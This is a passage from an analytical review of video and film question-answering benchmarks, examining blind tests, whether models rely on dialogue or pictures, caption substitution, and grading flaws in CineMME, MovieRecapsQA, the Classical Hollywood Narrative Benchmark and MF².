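Zhang and colleagues also ran blind tests on three general video benchmarks. On VideoMME, which has four options per question, GPT-5 scored 48.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. They conclude that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks from text alone. That overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. By the formula for chance accuracy in the first section, a model that answered about 44% of the questions from memory or by reasoning, and guessed the rest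 at random, would score 58.2%. For GPT-5's score, the equivalent figure is about 31%.

More worryingly, a benchmark can pass a blind test when it is released and fail it two years later. VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the day could answer without the video, but newer models can now guess many of those that were left. The gain from adding the video also often stayed flat or shrank as models improved.

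Guessable questions also harm training, because a model gets rewarded for answers it didn't need the video to find. GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in the Video-R1-260K training set without the video. When Zhang and colleagues removed those questions and trained a small open-weight model on the rest, it scored up to 6.2 points higher than when trained on the full set.

### Does a model that can guess still use the film?

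A model that can guess an answer without the film, such as that a climber is using a rope, may still use the film when it has it. Even on ALLVB, where the total score hardly changed, adding the frames switched 58 of the 300 answers between right and wrong. Some of these changes are probably random variation between two runs, but a model that didn't use the frames would be unlikely to change so many answers.

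The frames can also mislead a model. Song and colleagues examined 9,651 errors that models made with video and found that the blind model had answered 21% of those questions correctly.

A question with an unexpected answer is a better test of what a model relies on, because the obvious guess is wrong. One video in the audit shows a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, played backwards. Claude Opus 5 received a fixed set of frames and said that the insect turns into a butterfly, as did all nine open-weight models tested. When Claude Opus 5 could inspect the video with software tools, it correctly said that the butterfly turns back. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also answered correctly with tools.

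This kind of error seems to be common. Song and colleagues used model judges to sort the reference model's mistakes by cause, with detailed results for 35 of the 38 unbroken benchmarks. On 30 of these, the most frequent cause was that the model relied on expectations from language instead of the video. The median share of such errors was 54.6%. So models do sometimes let a plausible guess override the video, but a high blind score is not enough to show this without evidence like this error analysis.

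When guessing is hard, the strongest models get most of their score from watching. Song and colleagues removed questions that small models could answer by shortcuts, then selected 840 of the hardest left, a set also called Video-Index. Claude Opus 5 scored 21.3% on it blind and 56.8% with a fixed set of frames. GPT-6 Astra, using tools, rose from 18.7% to 79.3%, while human volunteers rose from 17.5% to 55.0%. The open-weight models reached at most 19.0% with video. Part of the gap between them and the leading models comes from the selection, since the filter used small open-weight models and kept questions they had failed. But the selection can't explain why the leading models gain so much from the video.

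Few of these results apply directly to films with sound, because the audit left out benchmarks that require audio and gave its models no speech or subtitles. None of the six film benchmarks compared in the previous section is among the 115. Passing a blind test is also fairly weak evidence that a question requires watching the film, since a question that can't be guessed from its wording may still be answerable from a single line of dialogue.

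## Do models answer from the dialogue or from the picture?

Lei and colleagues meant TVQA's two-part questions to need both dialogue and picture, but Winterbottom, Xiao and colleagues found in *On Modality Bias in the TVQA Dataset* (2020) that models did nearly as well without the picture. They trained versions of one model on different combinations of inputs. The best version with pictures and subtitles scored 72.1%. Subtitles alone gave 68.3% and pictures alone about 45%, compared with 20% for guessing. The pictures added little even to that 45%, since a similar model that Lei and colleagues had trained on only the questions and answer options scored 43.5%.

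The model scores each option separately from each input, then adds up the scores. When a version trained on all the inputs chose the right option, the pictures had on average given that option a lower score than the wrong ones. Winterbottom and colleagues conclude that training with subtitles led the model to suppress the pictures. The versions with subtitles did especially well on "why" and "how" questions, at about 82%, probably because television characters tend to state their reasons aloud.

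A model may rely on dialogue because the questions favour it or because the model itself does. In *Read, Look or Listen?*, Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023) gave people only the picture, only the subtitles or only the sound of TVQA scenes, and used the results to train classifiers that estimate which questions people can answer from each. The classifiers estimated that people could answer 63% of the questions from the picture, 61% from the subtitles and 62% from the sound, and more than 70% from at least two of the three. But MERLOT Reserve, a model trained on TVQA with all three inputs, scored 57% from the picture alone and 69% from the subtitles alone, which suggests that it favoured text more than the questions did.

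However, the classifiers were right on only 74–81% of test questions, and Lei and colleagues' participants did better with subtitles than with video, so the questions may also favour text a little. *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024) also found that models could answer many TVQA questions from either source alone. Questions that need both are much harder. MERLOT Reserve scored 83% on the original validation set but 41% on 150 questions by Madvil and colleagues that people could not answer from any single source.

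On a benchmark, the picture can also help more than the dialogue. *VIOLIN* (2020) tests whether viewers can judge if a statement about a video clip is true. People scored 73.85% with subtitles alone, 77.19% with video alone and 85.20% with both. Guessing gives about 50%.

### CineMME: when, what and who

Liu and colleagues designed CineMME to test separately whether a model finds the evidence in a clip and whether it can answer questions about it. The benchmark has 975 English-language clips, each 22 to 300 seconds long, in two overlapping tracks. In the grounding track, which has 546 clips, a model locates and transcribes the dialogue. In the reasoning track, which has 667, it answers 1,600 multiple-choice questions with six options each and 316 open-ended questions. The tracks share 238 clips, so researchers can check whether a model that locates and transcribes the dialogue well also answers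 questions well.

For each line of dialogue, the model reports the timing, the words and the position of the speaker's face on screen. Temporal intersection over union measures the accuracy of the timing by dividing the time the predicted and true intervals share by the total time they cover. If Marta speaks from second 10 to second 14 and the model puts her line at seconds 11 to 15, the intervals share three seconds and cover five, so the score is 60%. The average includes only lines that the scoring program matched to a prediction, so a line the model misses completely does not directly lower it.

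For the words, the measure is the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. If Daniel says "Was there any post today" and the model writes "Was there a post", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, so the rate is 40%. Lower is better.

To locate the speaker, the model draws a box around the face once per second. The scoring program then calculates a measure called video intersection over union. For each second, it divides the area shared by the model's box and the annotators' box by the total area the two boxes cover. It adds up these results and divides by the number of seconds in which the model or the annotators have a box. A model that scores 50% in three out of five such seconds and zero in the other two gets 0.5 × 3/5, or 30%.

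Google's Gemini-3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 68.34% for timing, with a word error rate of 28.99%. It scored only 7.74% for locating the speaker's face, which was still the best result of the nine models tested. Given only the sound, it scored 3.46%, presumably by guessing where faces usually are. A model could identify the right speaker and still score low by drawing the box badly. The targets are mostly small, and 86% of the boxes cover less than 15% of the frame.

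Gemini-3 Pro also had the highest multiple-choice score, at 67.66%. Six graduate volunteers scored 77.64% on 161 of the questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 83%. The ten-point gap is larger than sampling error, although the model answered nearly all 1,600 questions.

Finding the speaker's face seems to matter little for answering. Liu and colleagues took the clips that both tracks share and split them in half by how well Gemini-3 Pro had transcribed them. Its free answers scored 9 points higher, out of 100, on the half it had transcribed better. When they split the clips by how well it had located faces, its free answers scored 2 points lower on the better half. With about 140 questions, these differences are suggestive at most, and the multiple-choice answers showed no consistent pattern.

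### What happens without the picture

Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini-3 Pro the sound without the picture. The table shows its multiple-choice accuracy in each condition. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the difference, 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), which treats the two runs as independent.

| Category | Sound only | Sound and picture | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
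|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 67.54% | 79.39% | +11.9 | ±7.4 |
| Narrative | 69.02% | 65.74% | −3.3 | ±8.2 |
| Social | 70.88% | 68.04% | −2.8 | ±6.3 |
| Scene presentation | 63.61% | 59.25% | −4.4 | ±7.2 |
| Audio | 74.43% | 68.21% | −6.2 | ±7.2 |

Adding the picture clearly helps with perception. The drop on narrative questions is about eight questions out of roughly 250, which is well within sampling error. Both runs used the same questions, so a paired test like the one for ALLVB would be more sensitive. But even on that test, the drop would be significant only if adding the picture had changed at most about 17 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. On ALLVB, adding frames changed 58 out of 300.

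The result is firmer when the four categories other than perception are combined. Adding the picture lowers Gemini-3 Pro's accuracy on them from 69.4% to 65.3%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points on the difference. Over all five categories, the model scored 69.1% from sound alone and 67.7% with the picture added. Liu and colleagues suggest that the picture distracts models from the dialogue. That may be right, but the evidence from this model is weak, and there is hardly any for narrative questions alone.

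Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model from Alibaba, provides stronger evidence that images can interfere with transcription. Its word error rate rose from 36.77% with sound alone to 75.79% when it also received one frame per second, even though transcribing speech doesn't require images. Limiting the input to 16 frames per clip lowered the rate only to 72.20%, so the number of images is not the main problem.

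Sound alone can do so well partly because some of the questions are about what characters say. One narrative question is about the order in which a character, Lt. Baum, gives his reasons for thinking a planet isn't Earth. He says that Earth is blue, then asks about the ring around the planet, then where the moon is. A model that transcribes those three remarks has the answer. Even the perception category includes some questions about dialogue.

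### Blind tests and the wrong soundtrack

Liu and colleagues tested how much of a score comes from the clip by running controls on MiMo-v2.5, an open-weight model that Xiaomi released in April 2026. In the shuffled-audio control, the model gets the right picture with the soundtrack of an unrelated clip. Random guessing gives a score of 16.7%.

| Input to MiMo-v2.5 | All questions | Narrative | Perception |
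|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 33.19% | 31.76% | 30.22% |
| Picture only | 44.44% | 36.47% | 47.01% |
| Sound only | 50.56% | 48.63% | 58.21% |
| Picture and sound | 54.94% | 48.63% | 64.18% |
| Picture with unrelated sound | 43.34% | 40.39% | 43.45% |

The model gets about 43% of its above-chance score without the clip. Sound raises the score more than the picture does, and on narrative questions adding the picture to the sound made no difference. The soundtrack has to be the right one, since the model scored about the same with shuffled audio, which paired clips with unrelated tracks, as it did with no sound.

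Scores also vary between set-ups. In the main evaluation, the same model with both picture and sound scored 60.78% on the narrative questions, 12 points higher than in the controls. One known difference is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It was 0.7 in the main evaluation and 0 in the controls. The 12-point gap makes Gemini-3 Pro's three-point drop even harder to interpret.

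In a further control, Qwen3-Omni scored 45.25% with the right clip, 32.00% with a different clip from the same film or series, and 29.39% with a clip from another source. Recognising the source therefore helped the model only slightly.

When models had to write their own answers, the advantage of sound disappeared. Gemini-3 Pro scored 38.33 out of 100 from the picture alone, 38.17 from the sound alone and 43.75 from both. It scored 27.09 from the question alone, so the model grading the answers gave a fair amount of credit for plausible guesses.

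### Did the filtering make the picture look less useful?

CineMME's multiple-choice questions went through a filter that may have affected these comparisons. Small open-weight video models tried each draft question, and if one of them answered correctly, a stronger model used its reasoning to write more tempting wrong options. The question and the right answer stayed the same. Liu and colleagues tracked three models through two rounds of this:

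| Model | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 71.24% | 44.64% | 24.89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 68.24% | 46.78% | 20.17% |
| GLM-4.1V | 57.08% | 35.19% | 11.16% |

GLM-4.1V ended up well below the 16.7% expected from guessing. Difficulty alone should push a model's score towards chance, not below it, so the new options must have misled this model in particular. People later checked the questions and discarded bad ones, but the benchmark probably still understates how well models of this kind do compared with others. On the finished test, the open-weight models without sound scored between 22.56% and 36.88%, while OpenAI's GPT-5, also without sound, scored 63.50%. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, which explains some of the gap, but the filter may have widened it.

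The filter could also have biased the test towards sound. The three tracked models take no audio. If the models used for filtering took none either, they would have flagged questions that can be answered from the picture but not those that can be answered only from the sound. The finished test would then understate how useful the picture is in the clips. A second filter using models with sound but no picture would show how large this effect is.

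### MovieRecapsQA and its fact-based grading

MovieRecapsQA, published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, uses only written answers, so it has no wrong options to tune. Shaar and colleagues wrote the questions from the narration of recap videos for 60 films released between 1980 and 2024. In the main test, a model gets a recap clip averaging 73 seconds, without the narrator's voice, and the subtitles from the matching part of the film, which averages 14 minutes. The subtitles may therefore cover far more of the story than the pictures do.

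The grading uses atomic facts, which are short statements that GPT-4.1 extracted from the narration and that a judge can check individually. A program splits a model's answer into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 mini compares each claim with these facts and the subtitles. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported, contradicted or impossible to check, then gives the whole answer a factuality score from 0 to 5. It also gives a relevance score based on whether the claims address the question, regardless of whether they are true.

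One question is what a group does with something they have from "the father". The recap's answer is that they skin him and make a mask and breastplate from his skin. GPT-4o's answer was the same, and its three claims scored 5 for factuality. Amazon Nova Lite's answer, that the group burns the father's mask, scored 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, about a daughter's telephone call to her own father, a retired policeman, scored 0. The question deliberately leaves out identifying details, which makes guessing harder but also means a model can fail by picking the wrong scene.

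The seven models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o scored highest for overall factuality (3.99), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.76), Amazon Nova Lite (3.53), Qwen2.5-VL (3.47), Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.26), MiniCPM-o (3.21) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (2.96). Five people who answered a sample of 118 questions averaged 4.01.

The next table gives factuality scores by the source each question mainly depends on. "Proprietary" covers the GPT, Claude, Nova and Gemini models, which are not released for download. The changes for proprietary models exclude Nova, which was not run on dialogue alone.

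| Question depends on | Proprietary models | Change without picture | Open-weight models | Change without picture | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 3.63 | +0.49 | 3.21 | −0.01 | 4.17 |
| Picture | 3.15 | +0.73 | 3.05 | +0.02 | 3.84 |
| Both | 3.46 | +0.70 | 3.11 | +0.10 | 3.98 |

Both groups of models score lowest on questions about the picture, and so do people. Removing the picture raised factuality scores on all three kinds of question for five of the six models tested this way. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored lower on all three. The largest gain was Gemini 2.5 Flash's on picture questions, from 2.65 to 3.77.

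Models do better on picture questions when they can't see the picture, even though these questions are defined as ones that dialogue alone can't answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.93 on them from dialogue alone, slightly more than the 3.84 that people averaged after watching the clip. Either many of the labels, which a language model assigned, are wrong, or the grading favours answers taken from dialogue.

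The grading probably does favour models that see only subtitles. Shaar and colleagues give the judge the recap's facts and the subtitles but no video. The judge can easily confirm a claim that repeats the dialogue, but a true remark about something on screen counts as unsupported if the recap's narrator left it out. A model that sees only subtitles makes fewer such remarks. Relevance also rose without the picture, by 0.24 on picture questions for the proprietary models, so the answers had not simply switched to whatever the characters were talking about. But an answer can be relevant without being true, and neither score directly measures whether the model answered correctly.

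The published figures are not fully consistent either. GPT-4o scores 3.99 overall, but 3.76, 3.43 and 3.66 on the three kinds of question. An average can't be higher than every score in it, so the figures must come from different runs or different scoring. The discrepancy is about as large as GPT-4o's gain when the picture is removed.

### Perception or reasoning?

Shaar and colleagues blame the models' weakness on perception more than on reasoning, based on which subjects were hardest. Proprietary models scored 3.53 on questions about characters and 3.41 on plot, but only 2.98 on setting and technique, a category that includes lighting, camera work and surroundings. People scored 4.15 on that last category, 1.17 points above the proprietary models, compared with gaps of 0.54 for characters and 0.45 for plot. If reasoning were the main problem, the gap should be widest on questions that depend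 on motives and causes.

The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Setting and technique make up 8% of the benchmark, so the human score for them may rest on only about ten of the 118 sampled questions. The proprietary models also improved by 0.63 on this category without the picture, even though characters seldom say much about lighting. Grading may also account for part of that gap. And a high score on plot may mean only that the characters explain the plot aloud, so the model needed little reasoning.

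### Are the models just describing the picture?

On these tests, models are often worse at using the picture than at using dialogue. Gemini-3 Pro's overall score on CineMME did not drop when the picture was removed, and the models in MovieRecapsQA scored worst on questions about what is visible. These results are mostly evidence against the common suspicion that multimodal models score well by captioning what is on screen, without grasping the story.

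GPT-5 is an exception, scoring 63.50% on CineMME with 100 frames per clip and no sound. Gemini-3 Pro scored 69.1% on the same questions with sound and no picture. So a strong model can answer most of them from either source, much as people could with TVQA. Films and television often convey the same information through both action and dialogue.

Reporting only results with subtitles can also hide improvements in how a model uses the picture. On VideoMME, a general benchmark, *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) found that the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 61.56% from the transcript alone. The paper also tests a better way of choosing frames, which raised accuracy when the model had no subtitles but gave no advantage when it had them.

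Using the dialogue is still a legitimate way to answer questions about a film. Film-makers use dialogue to tell the story, and a viewer who ignored it would miss most plots. Lei and colleagues defended including subtitles in TVQA by saying that "it reflects the real world, where people interact through language". Dialogue helps with feelings and beliefs as well as events. In *AffToM* (2026), a benchmark about what people in group scenes believe and feel, adding subtitles to the video raised the multiple-choice accuracy of every model compared. A model that works out from a conversation why Marta burns the letter has understood something about the story, even if it didn't use the picture.

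Winterbottom and colleagues accept that subtitles belong in the test, but they object that in TVQA the subtitles replaced the picture instead of complementing it. This matters most when the dialogue contradicts the picture. When Marta tells Daniel that nothing came in the post, a model that relies on the dialogue will take her statement as true. To detect the lie, it needs the footage of her burning the letter. The dress in *Tight Spot* is a different case because the policeman's lie comes out later, in a way that dialogue could reveal. Questions about lies that only the picture exposes would show whether a model can use the picture to correct the dialogue. An average over ordinary questions can't show this, because the characters tell the truth most of the time.

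## Can a written description replace the film?

Subtitles turn a film's dialogue into text, and captions written by a model can do much the same for the picture. If a second model answers as well from the captions alone as a model given the film, the questions may test only surface description, depending on what the captions contain and how much the second model still has to infer.

### How researchers score a description

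*CLIP-CC-Bench* (Ali, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test how well models describe film clips. It uses 200 clips of about 90 seconds from more than 140 films and series. Four graduate students narrated the clips aloud, one student per clip, and the transcripts became reference descriptions averaging 402 words. The students left out the names of characters, actors and places so that recognising the film wouldn't help a model. The clips had to make sense without the rest of the film, and the prompt limited models to describing how the characters look and what they do.

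To compare a model's description with the reference, five embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The coarse score, *C*, is the similarity of the two whole texts. For the fine score, a program takes each sentence in the model's description, finds the most similar sentence in the reference, and averages these similarities to get *P*. It then does the same starting from the reference's sentences to get *R*, which falls if the model leaves things out. The scores combine as

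*F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and final score = 2*CF*/(*C* + *F*).

Of the 17 models tested, VideoLLaMA3 had the highest final score, 0.67, and the lowest was 0.48. Ali and colleagues' leaderboard splits VideoLLaMA3's result into a coarse score of 0.73 and a fine score of 0.63. A final score of 0.67 doesn't mean that the model described two thirds of the events correctly.

The program matches each sentence with the closest one regardless of position, so sentence order doesn't affect *F*. A model could describe the clip's events backwards, using the same sentences, and get the same fine score. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model the order of events or their causes.

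Here are two invented descriptions of the scene with Marta and Daniel:

- Reference: "A woman burns a letter so that her brother won't leave. He comes in and asks about the post, and she smiles and says there was none."
- Model: "A woman burns a letter because her brother is leaving. He comes in and asks about the post, and she smiles and says there was none."

In the reference, she burns the letter to keep him at home. In the model's version, he is going anyway, and she seems to burn it out of anger or grief. The second sentences are identical, so their similarity is 1. If the first sentences had a similarity of 0.9, then *P*, *R* and *F* would all be 0.95, well above every tested model's average. A description that gave the right cause in different words would probably score lower.

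Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found real cases of this problem outside film. An instruction to withhold a trial drug and an altered version that said to administer it had a similarity of 0.96. Frias also compared reversals made by changing a word or two with faithful paraphrases in new words. The reversal was closer to the original in all 180 comparisons, which used 20 original texts and nine set-ups of embedding models. But when the reversals and paraphrases shared about the same number of words with the original, the two best set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer 79–90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. So embeddings carry some information about meaning, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh it.

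One of the film clips shows the same weakness. In a snowy wood, an older man in a fur coat, carrying a gun, meets a man in a red jacket standing beside a horse. The description from the model LLaVA-OneVision said that the man in the red jacket held the rifle and the man in fur held a long stick, yet it ranked first for that clip. mPLUG-Owl3's description correctly said that the man in fur held the gun, and it ranked second. It was much shorter, which probably lowered its score for completeness. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests embedding models on a related error by swapping the participants in a sentence, such as a snake and a tiger.

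The 17 systems ranked almost identically under all five embedding models, and the ranking barely changed when Ali and colleagues resampled the clips. But embedding models that miss the same things will also produce similar rankings, and nobody has yet checked the scores against human judgements.

### Scoring a description by the questions it answers

Researchers can also test a description by giving it to a language model and asking it questions about the original. *CaptionQA* (2025) does this for still images. Some models with nearly equal scores on ordinary questions about images fell by up to 32% when the questions had to be answered from their captions.

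*Reframed* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to audio description. A language model writes questions from the audio description of one minute of film, and the respondent answers them from a different description of the same part. The model is instructed to skip anything that could be confused with a nearby event. A description that gets Marta's motive wrong loses marks if one of the questions is about why she burned the letter.

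These tests use questions to judge captions. Researchers can also use the same set-up to judge the questions, by checking whether a model needs the film to answer them.

### The Classical Hollywood Narrative Benchmark

The most useful comparison of captions with whole films comes from the Classical Hollywood Narrative Benchmark, which Bamman and colleagues published in August 2026. To find popular films, they used a model to extract weekly box-office takings from scans of *Variety* magazine from 1922 to 1979, and each year's top 100 films qualified.

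To find films that were out of copyright, they looked for those released before 1931 and later ones whose owners had registered the copyright but failed to renew it after 28 years. They excluded films based on a story that was still protected, such as *It's a Wonderful Life*. The 61 sound films that remained include *His Girl Friday*, *A Star Is Born* and *All Quiet on the Western Front*.

The questions have four options each and fall into eight categories. The table shows how many the team wrote and how many it kept.

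| Category | What the questions cover | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | What a scene does in the story, and whether characters reach their goals | 196 | 155 |
| Character | What characters do, say and wear, and how they relate to each other | 162 | 135 |
| Setting | Locations, and how people are placed in them | 115 | 100 |
| Objects | Things on screen, and their use in the plot | 115 | 92 |
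| Time and order | The order of events in the story and on screen | 68 | 53 |
| Viewpoint | Who knows what, and when | 58 | 49 |
| Portrayal of social groups | How the film depicts gender and identity | 36 | 22 |
| Symbolism | Recurring objects, sounds or actions that carry meaning | 29 | 22 |
| Total | | 779 | 628 |

To choose the 151 questions to drop, the team gave three models each question with only the film's title and year. Claude Opus 4.7 got 40.7% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team then kept questions, starting with those the fewest models had answered correctly, until the models' average accuracy on the kept questions reached 25%. These figures imply that all three models had answered nearly every discarded question correctly.

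The filter makes the benchmark harder to answer from memory, but some remembered answers may remain. The team chose the questions so that the average would be 25%. A model could still know some answers and do worse than chance on the rest.

Other evidence suggests that memory doesn't explain which films the models find easy. Bamman and colleagues found that accuracy was, if anything, lower on films with more web pages about them and on films the models could recognise from a few frames.

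### Scores from six kinds of input

The team compared several ways of giving a film to a model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the captions, for itself and the other models. It wrote the silent captions from one still every two seconds, and the captions with sound from video clips of about a minute with their audio. A program joined the captions in order, with time stamps, and the answering model received the whole text. Each score has a margin of error of at most 3.9 points.

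| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.5% | 22.1% | 25.2% | 26.6% |
| 256 silent frames | 29.1% | – | 34.2% | 39.3% |
| Captions of silent frames | 30.3% | 35.0% | 36.8% | 46.0% |
| Subtitles | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.2% | 48.1% |
| Captions of clips with sound | 32.8% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 58.9% |
| Full video with sound | – | – | – | 61.1% |

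Gemini 3 Flash did better with captions of silent frames than with the frames themselves. But this isn't a fair comparison of text and pictures, because the captions covered about ten times as many frames. For a 90-minute film, the captioner received about 2,700 frames, while the model that answered directly from the frames received 256.

The captions of clips with sound also beat the subtitles, by about nine to eleven points for every model except Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained almost nothing. The captions must therefore contain something useful besides the dialogue, possibly visible action, the speaker's identity or the captioner's interpretation of the scene.

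The full video scored only 2.2 points higher than the captions with sound. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so replacing the film with captions could do anything from lowering the score by nearly eight points to raising it by three. Bamman and colleagues reasonably call the captions competitive, but the result doesn't show that they are equivalent to the film.

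Both scores are also well below the 82.0% that people got on 133 questions. Those questions probably came from the pool before the memory filter was applied, though the paper doesn't specify this. They covered ten films, and their average of 13.3 per film is closer to the original average of 12.8 than to the filtered average of 10.3. The paper also describes the human test before it introduces the filter. The unfiltered questions might have been easier for people too.

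This can't account for the whole gap. If the ten films contained the usual share of questions that the filter later removed, and people got all of those right, they would still score about 78% on the rest, 17 points above Gemini 3 Flash with the full video. The sampling error on 133 questions is about 6.5 points either way. So the captions replaced the film only in that this model did about as well with them as with the video, and it missed much of what people understood.

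### If captions are enough, does the test measure only description?

The argument that such a benchmark measures only description combines two claims. The first is that the information needed to answer the questions can be written down, and the second is that answering from the written version takes no further inference. The caption experiment supports the first claim but doesn't test the second. Understanding a text can still require inference, as when readers of a detective novel work out who committed the crime.

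In the film about Marta, captions might record Daniel's announcement, the name on the envelope and the burning of the letter. These captions are surface description, but a model still has to connect the three details to explain what she did. If a caption stated her motive, the model could reach the same correct answer just by finding that sentence.

A caption can omit the answer to a shallow question yet contain enough to answer one that takes a lot of thought. *VQA* (2015), an early benchmark of questions about images, found that people did better with a caption than with the question alone, but significantly worse than with the image. It concluded that the questions required deeper understanding than captions usually capture. But one of its sample questions is about the colour of a shoe, which a caption can easily omit and which takes no deep understanding to see.

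The same caution applies to the audit of 115 video benchmarks, which used captions of 32 frames as one of its attacks. A benchmark that breaks under that attack doesn't require the answering model to see the video, but it may still require reasoning.

Captions can also do well because models are bad at using long videos. For *CapMem*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about first-person video, mostly about fine visible details. On videos longer than 20 minutes, 10 of the 12 models they tested did better with their own captions of 30-second stretches than with the video.

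The captions did better partly because they covered more frames. When six models got the same frames in both conditions, captions still scored 3.2 points higher on the long videos, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.1. On shorter videos, captions generally did worse than the video. This suggests that text is sometimes easier for a model to search than video, whatever the questions ask about.

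### Is there still something to work out?

The Hollywood results offer some evidence that answering from captions required inference. Four models read the same captions of clips with sound, and their scores ranged from 32.8% to 58.9%. If the captions had stated the answers plainly, any competent model should have found them, and the scores should have varied less.

But the weaker models may have failed for a simpler reason, such as losing track of a long text. Liang and colleagues found a gap between models even on their questions about visible details, where the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored on average 8.1 points higher than the small Qwen3.5-2B with the same 30-second captions. A gap between models therefore shows that reading the captions takes some skill, but that skill might not be following a story.

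Bamman and colleagues also had models search the captions for relevant passages instead of reading them all. If a single passage usually contained the answer, searching should have worked about as well. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 58.9% to 30.3%, and GPT-5-mini from 48.1% to 26.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell only from 45.9% to 41.2%, which is within the margin of error, so the other models' large drops may be due to poor searching. Claude's result suggests that a few passages are often enough, at least for the questions it can answer.

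*LF-VideoQA* provides stronger evidence, because it gave some models the complete screenplay from which the questions were written. Its questions are about what characters know and believe, and models answer in their own words. The best model, Qwen3.8 27B, stated only 51% of the claims that a complete answer needed. Failed inference doesn't account for all the missing claims, since a model can understand a point and leave it out. The answer key also has errors, and in a sample of 494 of its claims, two human checkers agreed that 80.4% were factually supported.

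The differences between types of question are more revealing, because the screenplay is equally long for all of them. On a score out of 1 that combines completeness and correctness, Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, got 0.64 on questions about how several characters' knowledge of a situation differs. It got only 0.20 on questions about what one character thinks another believes about a third, even though those answers needed fewer claims. The most likely reason is that such beliefs are rarely explicit in a screenplay, so the model has to infer them. Errors in the answer key may also explain some of the gap, since nested beliefs are hard to annotate.

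### The captioner's contribution

The captioner may already have made the inference that a question is supposed to test. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the Hollywood captions from whole clips, including the spoken dialogue, so the captions could include a motive that a character stated or that the model inferred. Good descriptions of films often include such interpretation. *Movie101v2* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that narrating a film for blind audiences involves inferring plot across several shots as well as describing visible details.

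If the captioner explains the plot, it has done the difficult step, and the second model shouldn't get credit for an inference it copied. The two models together may still have followed the story, so a high score wouldn't mean that the test measured only description.

The captioner, Gemini 3 Flash, could also have added details about the film from its training. Given five frames, it named the film correctly 28.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Bamman and colleagues looked for signs of this in the other models' scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read Gemini's captions, it tended to do better on the films where Gemini could answer more questions without seeing anything, with a correlation of 0.37. For GPT-5-mini the correlation was 0.22, which could be due to chance.

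The paper concludes that Gemini's knowledge of the films had entered its captions. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Even without the captions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to do well on the same films (correlation 0.28). Some films may have questions that are easier to guess, or the two models may remember some of the same films.

Captions from a weaker captioner, made without sound, replace a film less well. In *LF-VideoQA*, Qwen3.6 captioned silent ten-second pieces of recent films, then answered questions from its own captions. It scored 0.016 from the captions alone, 0.165 from subtitles alone, 0.244 from both, and 0.304 from subtitles with video frames. The captions evidently left out something that the model could get from the frames, even though the frames were five seconds apart.

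So whether captions are enough depends on the captioner, the reader and the questions. A more direct test would be to have people mark the questions whose answers the captions state outright, and to score the rest separately. A breakdown by question category would also help. Bamman and colleagues report only a total for each input, and the captions may have worked much better for identifying an object than for explaining why a character acted.

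## Can models follow the plot of a full-length film?

The paired claims in MF² cover memorable events from full-length films, so a model that has followed the story should be able to judge them. Zaranis and colleagues tested 22 models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, did best. Given still frames and subtitles, it judged both claims correctly in 63.8% of pairs, compared with 84.1% for people.

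### How the best model fails

On single claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.8% and people scored 90.5%. Comparing these scores with the pairwise ones shows how often a model or a person gives the same answer to both claims in a pair. One claim is true and the other false, so giving the same answer twice means getting exactly one right. If *a* is the accuracy on single claims and *p* is the pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs with the same answer twice is

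2(*a* − *p*).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro this comes to 2 × (79.8 − 63.8), or 32% of pairs, and for people to about 13%. Zaranis and colleagues also report the model's accuracy on true and false claims separately, which gives the rest of this breakdown:

| Answers to a pair | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, frames and subtitles | Gemini 2.5 Pro, frames only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.1% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
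| Same answer to both | 12.8% | 31.9% | 53.1% |
| – of which "false" to both | – | 23.5% | 43.6% |
| Both wrong | 3.1% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

With frames and subtitles, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in only about 4% of pairs, compared with about 3% for people. In most of the pairs it failed, the model rejected both claims. Its written explanations suggest that it often calls a claim false because it can't find confirmation, and the test has no option for "I can't tell".

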